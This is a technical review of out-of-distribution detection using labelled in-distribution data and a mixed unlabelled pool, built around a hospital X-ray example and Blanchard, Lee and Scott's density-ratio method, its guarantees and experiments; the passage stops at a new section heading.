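# Out-of-distribution detection with few labels and a large unlabelled pool

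## Out-of-distribution detection and the three uses of unlabelled data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes in a classifier's training data. A classifier trained on three diseases assigns one of them to every image, even an image of a fourth disease, and neural networks often do this with high confidence. An OOD detector marks such an image as unfamiliar so that a person can look at it. Inputs from the classes that the model should handle are called in-distribution (ID) data, and all other inputs are called OOD data or outliers.

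According to Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the term "out-of-distribution (OOD) detection" first appeared in 2017. Anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition and outlier detection address closely related problems, they write, but developed in isolation. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) attributes the main difference between open-set recognition and OOD detection to how researchers set up their benchmarks.

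*Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2020) describes a hospital with too few doctors, which will serve as a running example. A classifier diagnoses X-rays as they come in, and at the end of each week a detector searches that week's unlabelled images for signs of a new disease. Doctors examine the images it flags, label them and add them to the training data for the following week. The new disease is hard to spot because its X-rays look almost like those of known conditions. If it is contagious, though, several cases will probably turn up in the same batch. Suppose the known classes are healthy lungs, bacterial pneumonia and tuberculosis, and the new disease is a viral pneumonia.

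### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A detector usually computes an outlier score, a number that should be high for unfamiliar inputs, and compares it with a threshold. One simple score is the classifier's highest class probability with its sign reversed, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) use as a baseline in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. An X-ray gets a high score if the classifier gives no diagnosis much probability. Images that score above the threshold go to a doctor, and the rest keep the classifier's diagnosis.

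The detector can raise a false alarm by flagging an ID input, or miss an outlier by accepting it. In our example, a miss is a patient with the new virus who gets a diagnosis of something else. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and the right balance depends on the application. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) gives medical diagnosis as an example where misses are harmful, and monitoring large data streams as one where false alarms are the bigger nuisance.

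Suppose the hospital scores 25 X-rays, 20 from the known classes and five of the new disease. The five outliers score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.30. The four highest ID scores are 0.85, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, and the other sixteen are below 0.25. If the hospital flags everything above 0.60, it accepts 19 of the 20 ID images, or 95%, and raises one false alarm. It also misses two of the five outliers, those at 0.55 and 0.30. FPR95 is the miss rate when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so here it is 40%.

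AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counting half. The example has 20 × 5 = 100 such pairs. The outliers at 0.95 and 0.90 each score higher than all 20 ID images, the one at 0.80 scores higher than 19, the one at 0.55 higher than 18 and the one at 0.30 higher than 16. The outlier scores higher in 93 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector with an AUROC this high can still miss two in five of the patients it is meant to find.

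Neither number depends on how common outliers are, but the doctors' workload does. In a week with 1,000 X-rays, 20 of them showing the new disease, the same detector would flag about 49 known cases (5% of 980) and 12 new ones, so four in five flagged images would be false alarms.

FPR95 is also ambiguous, because FPR stands for "false positive rate" and papers disagree about which class is positive. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat ID images as positive, so a false positive is an outlier that the detector misses. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) follows the same convention. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat outliers as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of outliers. On the 25 X-rays,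 catching 95% of five outliers means catching all five. The threshold then has to drop to about 0.28, and four of the 20 ID images raise a false alarm. The same detector therefore has an FPR95 of 40% on these images under the first convention and 20% under the second.

The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines the metric as the proportion of outliers mistaken for ID data, but then interprets it as a propensity for false alarms, which are the opposite error. The confusion could matter in practice. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) recommends measurable requirements for detectors and offers the template "a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%". An engineer who applies the wrong convention to this template will control the wrong error. From here on, this report uses *false alarm*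 and *miss* for the two errors, and FPR95 always means the miss rate defined above. AUROC is the same under either convention if the score is reversed along with the positive class.

### What the pool contains

The week's unlabelled X-rays are an example of an unlabelled pool, in which ID data and outliers occur together. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, describe such a pool as a mixture of two distributions:

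$$P_{\text{pool}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi\,P_{\text{out}}$$

Here $P_{\text{in}}$ is the distribution of ID inputs, $P_{\text{out}}$ is the distribution of outliers, and π is the contamination proportion, the share of outliers in the pool. Each pool image comes from $P_{\text{out}}$ with probability π and from $P_{\text{in}}$ otherwise, and nobody records which. More than a decade later, Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, and Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, use the same equation for what they call wild data, the inputs a classifier receives once it is in service. Such data cost almost nothing to collect and can contain the same outliers the detector will face.

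The outliers can have any distribution, and π need not be small, but the equation requires the ID distribution $P_{\text{in}}$ to be the same in the pool as in the labelled data. Suppose the hospital took its labelled X-rays on an old scanner and this week's on a new one. Every image in the pool then differs in contrast from every labelled image, whatever the patient has, and a method that looks for differences between the pool and the labelled data will detect the change of scanner. Hodge and her co-authors call this kind of change covariate shift: the inputs change while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. It is also easy to violate the requirement in subtler ways. For example, tuberculosis may be twice as common this week as in the labelled set, or doctors may have picked textbook cases to label.

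### Class labels and membership labels

A class label identifies which known class an input belongs to, for instance that an X-ray shows tuberculosis. A membership label records only that the input is in-distribution (ID). A class label for a known class implies a membership label, but not the reverse. Membership labels can take much less work to obtain. A radiologist has to read an X-ray to give it a class label, but an X-ray taken before a virus existed cannot show the disease it causes. An old archive therefore supplies membership labels, at least with respect to that disease, without anyone reading the images.

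Having too few class labels weakens the classifier and every score that depends on it. A network trained on ten examples of tuberculosis may give middling probabilities to ordinary tuberculosis cases, and a confidence-based score cannot separate these cases from outliers. The network is also less likely to learn the details that distinguish one lung disease from another, which may also be needed to detect a new one. *A Unifying Review* reports that information about classes within the normal data has helped detectors find semantic outliers, which differ from normal data in what they depict.

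Too few membership labels leave the extent of the ID data uncertain. Rare but legitimate forms of a known disease may be missing from the labelled set, in which case the detector will flag them. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The hospital can estimate it on ID images kept out of training, but with only 100 of them, the 95% threshold depends on the few highest scores. Because of sampling error, the false-alarm rate on future patients could then be anywhere from about 2% to about 11%. With 10,000 images, it would stay within roughly half a percentage point of 5%. The hospital can't measure the miss rate with any number of ID labels, because that requires outliers.

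### Three uses of the pool

**Learning better features of ID data.** When π is small, most of the pool is ID, and a network can use it to learn what chest X-rays look like before seeing many diagnoses. One way is self-supervised pretraining, in which the network solves a task that needs no labels, such as matching two crops of the same image. Another is pseudo-labelling, in which the model's confident predictions on the pool serve as extra class labels. Outliers contaminate this training. According to *C-Score* (2026), an outlier can receive a confident prediction and enter training just as an ID image would. If the classifier confidently labels a viral pneumonia as bacterial, that image becomes a training example of bacterial pneumonia, and the next viral case becomes easier to miss.

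**Supplying examples of outliers.** Here the outliers that contaminate the pool are the useful part. Hendrycks and his co-authors had already shown that training on outlier examples helps, using a separate collection of web images as the outliers. With CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, this cut the baseline's false-alarm rate from 34.9% to 9.5% at a threshold that catches 95% of outliers. Katz-Samuels and his co-authors object that a dataset collected offline may not resemble the outliers seen in deployment, and that somebody has to remove the in-distribution images from it. A pool collected in deployment is a better match, but its outliers are unlabelled. A method can train against the whole pool while limiting false alarms on the labelled data, which is the idea behind Blanchard, Lee and Scott's proof that a pool helps. It can also extract likely outliers first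 and train on those, as Du and colleagues do, and as *Medix* (2025) does with a filter based on medians.

These two uses are competing options for the same images. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (2026) compares them when each class has only a few labels. Its method, which exposes the network to the pool's outliers, outperforms self-supervised pretraining followed by supervised training.

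**Estimating π or a threshold.** Suppose the detector accepts 95% of ID images but only 89% of the pool. Accepted ID images make up (1 − π) × 95% of the pool. This share cannot exceed 89%, so π must be at least 6.3%, before allowing for sampling error. The hospital now knows that something new has arrived, but not which patients have it. An upper limit is harder to establish. Blanchard and colleagues point out that a pool with 10% outliers is indistinguishable from one with 30% outliers of which two thirds look exactly like ID data. Determining π therefore requires an assumption that rules out such hidden outliers. Once π is known, a method can also estimate how many outliers a given threshold misses.

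### The word "semi-supervised"

In ordinary machine learning, "semi-supervised" means a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Blanchard and colleagues and Țifrea and colleagues use it for labelled ID data plus a mixed unlabelled pool. This usage doesn't imply that labels are scarce, and Țifrea and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments have as many as 40,000 labelled images.

The term "semi-supervised" has further meanings in anomaly detection. Ruff, Vandermeulen, Görnitz and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, reserve it for training that also includes some labelled anomalies, and *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses it the same way. Others use it for training on ID data alone, which *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* calls confusing. Hodge and colleagues' definition covers both training with a small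 set of labels and ID-only training. Checking whether training includes a mixed pool, and whether any outlier is labelled, is safer than relying on the term. Even a few labelled outliers change the problem: *Bridging* cites a comparison in which methods with 1% labelled anomalies beat unsupervised ones.

### Which outliers, and which test

Near outliers resemble the ID data, as unseen classes of the same dataset do, while far outliers come from visibly different data. The viral pneumonia is a near outlier, and a photograph of a street sign would be a far one. Near outliers are much harder to detect. Țifrea and colleagues tested Gram, an inductive detector (one that learns from ID data alone, without a pool). Its AUROC was 1.00 with CIFAR-10 as ID data and photographs of house numbers as outliers, but fell to 0.67 with five CIFAR-10 classes as ID data and the other five as outliers.

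Benchmarks differ in how they separate near from far out-of-distribution data. *MultiOOD* (2024) counts held-out classes of the same dataset as near and other datasets as far. *OpenOOD* (2022) uses visual style instead, so it counts CIFAR-100, a separate dataset of similar photographs, as near to CIFAR-10.

Seen outliers come from a source present in the pool, and unseen outliers appear only at test time. If the hospital trains on a pool from March that contains the viral pneumonia, a fungal infection that first appears in June is unseen. Katz-Samuels and colleagues test both situations, and *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) allows the pool and the test set to have no outlier classes in common. There is reason to expect worse results on unseen outliers. Ruff and colleagues argue that a classifier trained on particular anomalies learns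 to recognise similar ones, but anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly, including cases unlike those it trained on.

Transductive evaluation tests a method on the same unlabelled inputs that it trained on. This is appropriate when the goal is to label those inputs, as when the hospital wants to know which of this week's patients have the new disease. *Semi-supervised multiple testing* (2021) has the same goal. But a detector that will also screen next week's patients should be tested on X-rays from outside the pool, because a flexible network can fit peculiarities of the images it trained on.

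## Telling known data from unlabelled data: Blanchard, Lee and Scott

A detector trained on ID data alone can estimate how common each kind of input is among the ID data and flag the rare ones. Scott and Blanchard's *Novelty detection* (2009) showed that adding an unlabelled pool makes a better detector possible, and a year later Blanchard and colleagues added further theory and a larger experiment. Their method trains a classifier to separate the labelled ID data from the pool, as if everything in the pool were an outlier. Many of these labels are wrong, since most of the pool may be ID. With enough data, the wrong labels do no harm, because the best detector for separating ID data from the pool is also the best for separating ID data from actual outliers.

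### The density ratio

Let $h_0(x)$ be the density of ID data at input $x$, and $h_1(x)$ the density of outliers. If the hospital knew both, the best outlier score would be the ratio $h_1(x)/h_0(x)$. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, among all tests with a given false-alarm rate, the one that flags inputs with a high enough ratio misses the fewest outliers. This is because flagging a small region adds false alarms in proportion to $h_0$ and catches outliers in proportion to $h_1$, so flagging the regions with the highest ratio catches the most outliers for a given false-alarm rate.

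The hospital has no sample of known outliers from which to estimate $h_1$, but it does have a sample from the pool, whose density is $(1-\pi)h_0 + \pi h_1$. Dividing by $h_0$ gives

$$\frac{h_{\text{pool}}(x)}{h_0(x)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\frac{h_1(x)}{h_0(x)}$$

For any π above 0, the left side rises whenever $h_1/h_0$ rises, so the two ratios rank all inputs in the same order. If the hospital sets each ratio's threshold so that 5% of ID images exceed it, both ratios flag the same images. The left side's threshold depends on π, but the hospital can set that threshold using the ID data, without knowing π.

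Earlier work on this kind of data often needed π. The problem is a form of learning from positive and unlabelled examples, in which one class has labels and the rest of the data have none. Blanchard and colleagues cite two logistic-regression methods that assume π is known and another method that relies on a particular sampling scheme to estimate it.

The same formula shows that inductive detection makes an assumption about the outliers. Flagging inputs where $h_0$ is low amounts to using $1/h_0$ as the score, which matches $h_1/h_0$ only if $h_1$ is constant wherever ID data occur. Such a detector is optimal for outliers spread evenly over the ID region, but there is little reason to expect cases of a new disease to be spread that way.

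### A worked example

Suppose the hospital reduces each X-ray to one measurement. Across the known conditions, this measurement follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In patients with the new virus, the mean is also 0, but the standard deviation is only 0.1. Every viral case therefore looks typical, and the only sign of the disease is an excess of measurements near 0.

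With 5% false alarms allowed, a detector of low-density inputs flags measurements beyond ±1.96. It catches practically no viral cases, because a viral case would have to lie 19.6 standard deviations from the mean of viral cases to be flagged. Its AUROC is about 0.06, far worse than guessing, because it gives most outliers lower scores than most ID inputs.

The density ratio here is

$$\frac{h_1(x)}{h_0(x)} = 10\,e^{-49.5x^2}$$

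which is highest at 0. The best test therefore flags the middle. An interval from −0.063 to 0.063 contains 5% of the ID data and 47% of the viral cases, and ranking inputs by this ratio gives an AUROC of 0.94. If 10% of the pool is viral, the ratio of pool density to ID density runs from 0.9 in the tails to 1.9 at zero, and the threshold sits at about 1.72. If 1% is viral, the ratio runs only from 0.99 to 1.09 and the threshold is about 1.07. The flagged interval is the same in both cases.

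π does change how much data the hospital needs to find that interval. In a pool of 1,000 images with 10% viral cases, about 92 measurements fall inside it, compared with the 50 expected without the virus. With 1% viral cases the count is about 54, and an excess of four can't be distinguished from random variation of about seven. Even a hospital that already suspected this interval would need a pool of roughly 12,000 images for the excess to reach two standard deviations.

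The ratio test is optimal for the outliers in the pool, but it gives no protection against a kind of outlier that the pool lacks. For example, a measurement of 8 would be extremely unusual for a patient with any known condition, and just as unusual for a patient with the virus. The ratio there is practically at its minimum, so the test accepts the measurement.

### Neyman-Pearson classification

In practice nobody knows the densities, so the detector has to be learned from samples. Ordinary classifiers minimise the overall share of errors, which is a poor goal here because if 2% of patients have the new disease, a detector that never flags anyone is right 98% of the time. *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning* (Scott and Nowak, 2005) studies a different objective, in which the user sets a limit α on the rate of one kind of error and the algorithm minimises the rate of the other.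 In its tumour diagnosis example, α caps the fraction of healthy patients sent for unnecessary treatment or screening, and the algorithm minimises the fraction of cancers missed. This approach, called Neyman-Pearson classification, doesn't require anyone to specify how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. It also doesn't assume that cancer is as common in the training data as in the population, which is probably untrue of data from a cancer research institution.

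Scott and Nowak assumed labelled examples of both classes. *Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection* (2025) still works in this kind of setting, with plentiful ID data and a few labelled outliers. Scott and Blanchard replaced the labelled outliers with the unlabelled pool.

To see why this works without densities, let $R_0(f)$ be the false-alarm rate of a detector $f$, $R_1(f)$ its miss rate, and $R_{\text{pool}}(f)$ the share of the pool that it accepts. The accepted part of the pool consists of missed outliers and correctly accepted ID inputs:

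$$R_{\text{pool}}(f) = \pi R_1(f) + (1-\pi)\,(1 - R_0(f))$$

If the false-alarm rate stays at α, the second term is constant. Accepting as little of the pool as possible is then the same thing as missing as few outliers as possible. Theorem 1 of Blanchard and colleagues makes this precise, and also covers detectors that are only nearly optimal. Write $R_1^*$ and $R_{\text{pool}}^*$ for the lowest values achievable within the limit α by the class of detectors under consideration. Subtracting the equation for the best detector from the equation for $f$ gives

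$$R_1(f) - R_1^* = \frac{1}{\pi}\Big[\big(R_{\text{pool}}(f) - R_{\text{pool}}^*\big) + (1-\pi)\big(R_0(f) - \alpha\big)\Big]$$

The derivation assumes that the best detector's false alarm rate equals the allowed maximum. Some classes of detectors contain none with exactly that rate, and in those cases Blanchard and colleagues let the detector decide partly at random.

Using the pool multiplies small errors by a factor of 1/π. Suppose a detector accepts one percentage point more of the pool than the best one does, and has a false-alarm rate of 6% where the limit was 5%. With π = 0.1, its miss rate is 19 points above the best possible. With π = 0.02, the same errors add 99 points, so the detector could miss nearly every outlier even if the best detector missed hardly any. The false-alarm term is needed because flagging extra ID images also reduces the accepted share of the pool, which can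 make a detector look better at finding outliers than it is.

### What finite samples guarantee

Theorem 2 turns this into a guarantee for a specific procedure. From a fixed class of detectors, it considers those that flag at most slightly more than α of the labelled ID sample, and picks the one that accepts the least of the pool. The guarantee depends on the class's VC dimension $V$, a standard measure of flexibility: the largest number of points for which the class contains a detector for every possible way of flagging some and accepting the rest. With $m$ labelled ID examples and $n$ pool examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the bounds should read

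$$R_0(f) - \alpha \le c\,\varepsilon_m, \qquad R_1(f) - R_1^* \le \frac{c}{\pi}\,(\varepsilon_m + \varepsilon_n), \qquad \varepsilon_k = \sqrt{\frac{V\log k - \log\delta}{k}}$$

where $c$ is a constant.

Both the 2009 and the 2010 paper print $\varepsilon_n$ instead of $\varepsilon_m$ in the false-alarm bound, which looks like a slip. Taken literally, the printed bound would let a hospital with ten labelled X-rays and a million unlabelled ones set its false-alarm rate almost exactly, although only the ten labelled images carry information about that rate. The Scott and Nowak result used in the proof ties the tolerance for each class to the number of examples of that class, which also suggests that $\varepsilon_m$ was intended. The bound on misses contains both terms and is unaffected.

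The correction matters when labels are few, because collecting more unlabelled images reduces $\varepsilon_n$ but not $\varepsilon_m$. Past a certain point, a larger pool improves neither bound. Low contamination makes this worse. If π falls by a factor of ten, keeping the same bound on misses takes roughly a hundred times as many images, both in the pool and in the labelled set. The labelled images need only membership labels, though.

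Theorem 2 also covers precision, the share of flagged inputs that are outliers. Here the error includes a factor of one over the share of the pool that the best detector flags. That share is at least (1 − π)α, so when outliers are rare the factor stays near or below 1/α, however small π gets. But the best achievable precision may be low, as in the first section's example, where four in five flagged images were false alarms.

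Earlier upper bounds, including the one by Blanchard and colleagues, shrink roughly as $\sqrt{V/n}$. Kalan and Kpotufe (2024), in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, knew of no proof that this was the best possible rate, and asked whether the square root is unavoidable. They found that the answer depends on whether the class of detectors "separates three points", meaning that it contains two detectors that both accept some input $x_0$, while one flags $x_1$ and accepts $x_2$, and the other does the reverse. Every class with a VC dimension of at least 3 separates three points. For classes that do, no method can guarantee a faster rate than $\sqrt{V/n}$ across all pairs of distributions. For other classes, the rate is $V/n$ or the excess error is exactly zero.

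The difference arises because choosing between two regions that each contain something the other lacks requires estimating which holds more outliers, and those estimates improve only with the square root of the sample size. If one region contains the other, a single data point in the gap shows that the larger region catches more. Thresholds on a fixed score produce nested regions, so a hospital that trusts its existing outlier score needs hardly any outlier data. It can flag as much as the false-alarm limit allows. It would need the pool if it still had to learn which direction is suspicious.

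Their lower bound shows that, for Neyman-Pearson classification in general, the square root is not an artefact of the proofs. The bound doesn't automatically apply to a pool with a known, fixed π, because such a pool always contains the ID distribution, so its distribution can't be arbitrary.

### What ID data alone cannot settle

In ordinary classification with labelled examples of every class, unlabelled data usually have little effect on how fast the error falls. Blanchard and colleagues argue that in outlier detection the pool is essential, and the worked example shows why. If the ID distribution stays the same but the new disease has a standard deviation of 3, the best test at 5% false alarms flags measurements beyond ±1.96 and catches 51% of the outliers. Flagging the middle interval, which was best before, would catch under 2%. The labelled ID data have the same distribution in both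 cases, so no algorithm that uses only those data can be optimal in both, however many examples it has. A pool distinguishes the two cases because its surplus over the ID data is in the middle in the first and in the tails in the second.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, give a general theory of this limit. In their setting, an algorithm trains on labelled ID data without an unlabelled pool. Each problem specifies an ID distribution, an outlier distribution and the share of outliers at test time. They call OOD detection learnable for a set of problems and a class of classifiers if some algorithm's expected loss approaches the lowest that any classifier in the class can achieve, at a rate that holds for every problem in the set.

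If the set contains all possible problems, detection is not learnable for any class of classifiers except trivial classes, in which every classifier draws the same boundary between ID data and outliers. One cause is that the ID and outlier distributions can overlap, so some inputs could come from either. The best rule accepts these inputs when outliers are very rare and flags them when outliers are very common. ID data alone contains no information about how common outliers are, so an algorithm trained only on that data returns the same rule in both cases.

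Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection is unlearnable over all non-overlapping problems if the class of detectors has a finite VC dimension, can flag any given input, and includes detectors that accept infinitely many inputs. In supervised learning, by contrast, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees learnability. For the neural networks they analyse, detection over all non-overlapping problems is learnable for some architecture exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but an algorithm with no further assumptions might have to see a large share of all possible images, which is impractical.

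Fang and colleagues' positive results depend on narrowing the set of problems. With finitely many ID distributions and bounded inputs, OOD detection is learnable if and only if, for each ID distribution, a single rule is nearly optimal both on the ID data and on every outlier distribution that might accompany it. For far outliers, which are at least some minimum distance from the ID data, a nearest-neighbour detector converges to the best performance if the inputs lie in a bounded, closed region and the ID classes themselves are learnable. Near outliers may overlap with the ID data, and the paper leaves open when detecting them is feasible.

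Fang and colleagues' results are not fully comparable with those of Blanchard and colleagues. Fang and colleagues require low loss whatever the share of outliers, while the pool method fixes a false-alarm limit in advance. This difference is not the only reason for the gap between the two settings, because *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of Fang and colleagues' paper, proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of outliers.

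Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider such results too pessimistic. They distinguish uniform from non-uniform learnability. Roughly, a uniform guarantee requires one sample size that is enough for every problem, while a non-uniform guarantee allows harder problems to need more data. Several negative results become positive under the weaker requirement. It doesn't help with the two diseases above, though, because extra ID data never show whether the outliers lie in the middle or in the tails.

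### When the pool contains no outliers

All of the pool method's guarantees require π > 0. In a week without the new disease, the pool and the labelled data come from the same distribution, so their density ratio is 1 everywhere. A classifier trained to separate them can only fit chance differences, and its scores on future patients are no better than random. The inductive detector is unaffected because it does not use the pool.

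Blanchard and colleagues' remedy is a hybrid method that mixes a small proportion $p$ of artificial points into the pool, scattered uniformly over the region where ID data occur. If the pool holds no real outliers, the only outliers to detect are the artificial ones, and flagging low-density inputs detects them best, so the hybrid behaves like the inductive detector. If the pool does hold real outliers and $p$ is small, they influence the detector more than the artificial points do.

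Suppose 10% of the pool in the worked example are viral cases (standard deviation 0.1 again), and we apply the compromise by replacing a tenth of the pool with points spread evenly between −5 and 5. At 5% false alarms, the best test now flags measurements within 0.052 of zero and those between 2.64 and 5 in absolute value. It catches about 40% of the viral cases, down from 47%, but it flags many odd measurements that the pure ratio test would accept. The artificial points therefore give some protection against outliers absent from the pool.

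Theorem 3 shows why $p$ is hard to choose. When π = 0, the bound on the hybrid's extra misses, now counted on uniform outliers, contains a factor of 1/$p$, which favours a large $p$. When π is positive, the bound on extra misses among the real outliers includes the term $p/(\pi(1-p))$, which favours a small $p$. With π = 0.1, even $p$ = 0.01 adds ten percentage points to the bound, and $p$ = 0.1 adds more than 100, so the bound no longer rules anything out. The worked example lost only seven points at $p$ = 0.1, so this worst-case bound can be far too pessimistic.

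### How many outliers the pool contains

The detector doesn't need π, but the hospital might want to know how many of this week's patients have something new. The hidden outliers mentioned in the first section make the answer ambiguous even when no patient group looks exactly like ID data. Suppose the new disease's measurements have a standard deviation of 2. Their density is then at least half the ID density at every point, so the disease's distribution is an equal mixture of the ID distribution and some other distribution. A pool with 20% of these patients therefore has the same distribution as a pool with 10% of patients from that other distribution.

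Blanchard and colleagues resolve this by defining an outlier distribution as a proper novelty if it is not a mixture containing a positive share of the ID distribution. They prove that every pool distribution that differs from the ID distribution splits in exactly one way into ID data and a proper novelty. The π in that split is the smallest share of outliers that can explain the difference. For a proper novelty, the density ratio $h_1/h_0$ comes arbitrarily close to 0 somewhere, so π equals 1 minus the lowest value of $h_{\text{pool}}/h_0$. If some of the outliers do imitate ID data, this π underestimates the true share of outliers, but it is still a valid lower bound.

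Any detector supplies a lower limit as well:

$$\pi \ge 1 - \frac{R_{\text{pool}}(f)}{1 - R_0(f)}$$

This calculation gave the 6.3% in the first section. How tight the limit is depends on the detector, and a detector that is good for screening patients can be bad for this purpose. In the worked example with a true π of 10%, the test with 5% false alarms gives a limit of only 4.4%. Flagging everything within 0.3 of zero raises false alarms to 24%, which would be too many for clinical use, but it misses almost no viral cases and gives a limit of 9.96%.

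With finite samples, the hospital has to add a margin of error to the accepted share of the pool and subtract a margin from the accepted share of ID data. Suppose it trained the earlier detector, which accepts 95% of ID images and 89% of the pool, on separate data. If it measured each rate on 10,000 images, standard margins put π at 3.5% or more, with at least 90% confidence. With 1,000 images each, the lower limit on π falls below zero and the hospital can't conclude anything. A limit above zero is also evidence that the pool differs from the ID data.

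Blanchard and colleagues' formula also allows a search over a whole class of detectors for the best limit, using the same data, but the margins then have to hold for every detector in the class at once. These margins are wide because the guarantee makes no assumption about the distributions. For a class of VC dimension 10, confirming a six-point gap between the two rates would take about 1.5 million images on each side.

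Blanchard and colleagues prove, however, that no upper confidence limit on π can hold for all distributions and still be informative, except when the set of possible inputs is finite. For example, a new disease could have the same image distribution as the ID data, except that it never produces images in a tiny region that holds one ID image in a million. That missing region makes the disease a proper novelty. But a pool of 1,000 ID images has a 99.9% chance of containing none from the region, and it then can't be distinguished from a pool of 1,000 patients who all have the disease. A valid upper limit must therefore allow for π = 1 even when every image in the pool is ID.

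The same argument rules out a general guarantee on the accuracy of any estimate of π. Their lower bound converges to the true share of proper novelties as both samples grow, if the class of detectors grows suitably with them. But for any fixed sample sizes, there are distributions on which the average error exceeds a constant that doesn't depend on those sizes. A detection threshold based on π therefore requires either an added assumption or a one-sided bound.

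### Eighteen datasets

Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure in Theorem 2 is computationally infeasible and that its bounds are usually too loose to be useful. For their experiments, they estimated the densities with kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every data point and adds the curves up. The inductive detector used only the estimated ID density, while the pool method used the ratio of pool density to ID density. Three hybrids added uniformly distributed points equal in number to 10%, 50% or 100% of the pool. Theorem 1 applies to the density-ratio method too, because it relates the two kinds of error for any detector.

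They took 18 standard two-class datasets, treated one class as ID and the other as outliers, and averaged over 100 random splits (20 for two of the datasets). They used half of each test set as the pool and measured AUROC on the other half, which no method had trained on. They chose the bandwidth, which sets the width of the bell curves, by cross-validation without outlier labels. Labelled ID examples were few, averaging between about 57 and 2,900 per dataset and fewer than 600 in 15 of them. Many of the pools were also small, and at π = 0.1 those of the smallest datasets held fewer than ten outliers.

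The largest gains came where the inductive detector was worse than guessing. On *splice*, a dataset with 60 features, the inductive detector had an AUROC of 0.415, compared with 0.935 for the pool method at π = 0.5. On *ionosphere*, the figures were 0.256 and 0.926. Like the viral cases in the worked example, these outliers tend to lie where ID data are dense. The advantage shrank quickly as outliers became rarer. On *splice*, the pool method's AUROC fell to 0.702 at π = 0.2, 0.630 at π = 0.1 and 0.523 at π = 0.

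To compare across datasets, Blanchard and colleagues ranked the five methods on each one, with 1 for the best, and averaged the ranks:

| π | Inductive | Pool method | Hybrid, 100% uniform | Hybrid, 50% uniform | Hybrid, 10% uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.89 | 4.39 | 2.72 | 2.89 | 3.11 |
| 0.1 | 2.83 | 4.00 | 2.83 | 2.28 | 3.06 |
| 0.2 | 3.28 | 3.83 | 2.61 | 2.56 | 2.72 |
| 0.5 | 4.28 | 1.94 | 3.44 | 3.00 | 2.33 |

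Two methods differ significantly, at the 10% level, if their average ranks are more than 1.30 apart. The pool method is significantly better than the inductive one at π = 0.5 and significantly worse at π = 0. At π = 0.1 the inductive method ranks better, 2.83 against 4.00, but the difference is just short of significant. At π = 0.2 the pool method ranks last. For a hospital where one patient in ten or fewer has the new disease, these results don't support using the plain density ratio on samples of this size.

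However, ranks don't measure how much a method wins or loses by. At π = 0.2, the pool method beats the inductive one on only eight of the 18 datasets, but its average AUROC is 0.75, against 0.72 for the inductive method, because its wins are large and most of its losses are smaller. At π = 0.1, it wins on seven datasets and its average drops to 0.70, while the hybrid with 50% uniform points averages 0.74 and has the best rank. That hybrid contains far more artificial points than the theory justifies at π = 0.1, which is another sign that the bound is conservative.

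Blanchard and colleagues report that the pool helps most on datasets with 18 or more features, and suggest that the uniformity assumption breaks down in high dimensions. Consistent with this, all seven datasets where the pool method wins at π = 0.1 have at least 20 features. But high dimension doesn't guarantee that the pool helps. On *sonar*, which has 60 features, about 57 labelled ID examples and a pool of at most 50, the pool method scores 0.556 against the inductive detector's 0.688. Kalan and Kpotufe note that density-ratio estimation can require exponentially more data as the dimension grows, unless the distributions are favourable. Neural networks avoid estimating densities but can memorise which images came from the pool, a problem that Țifrea and colleagues took up a decade later.

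In a second set of experiments, Blanchard and colleagues used the whole test set both as the pool and for evaluation. The pool method did better, with its average rank at π = 0.5 improving from 1.94 to 1.44. They attribute the improvement to the pool being twice as large. But the evaluation was also transductive, so we can't tell from the ranks how much of the improvement would carry over to future patients.

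## Choosing a threshold that guarantees a detection rate

The pool method of Blanchard and colleagues fixes the false-alarm rate and misses as few outliers as it can, but it may still miss many. A hospital that fears missed cases more than false alarms may prefer to fix the detection rate, the share of outliers it catches, and accept whatever false-alarm rate results. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, showed how to do this for any existing outlier score, given a pool and an upper bound on π. They train the detector on ID data alone and use the pool only to set the threshold. Their example is a survey of freshwater insects, where a scientist examines every alarm and may already know roughly what share of specimens belongs to unfamiliar species.

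### From the pool's scores to the outliers' scores

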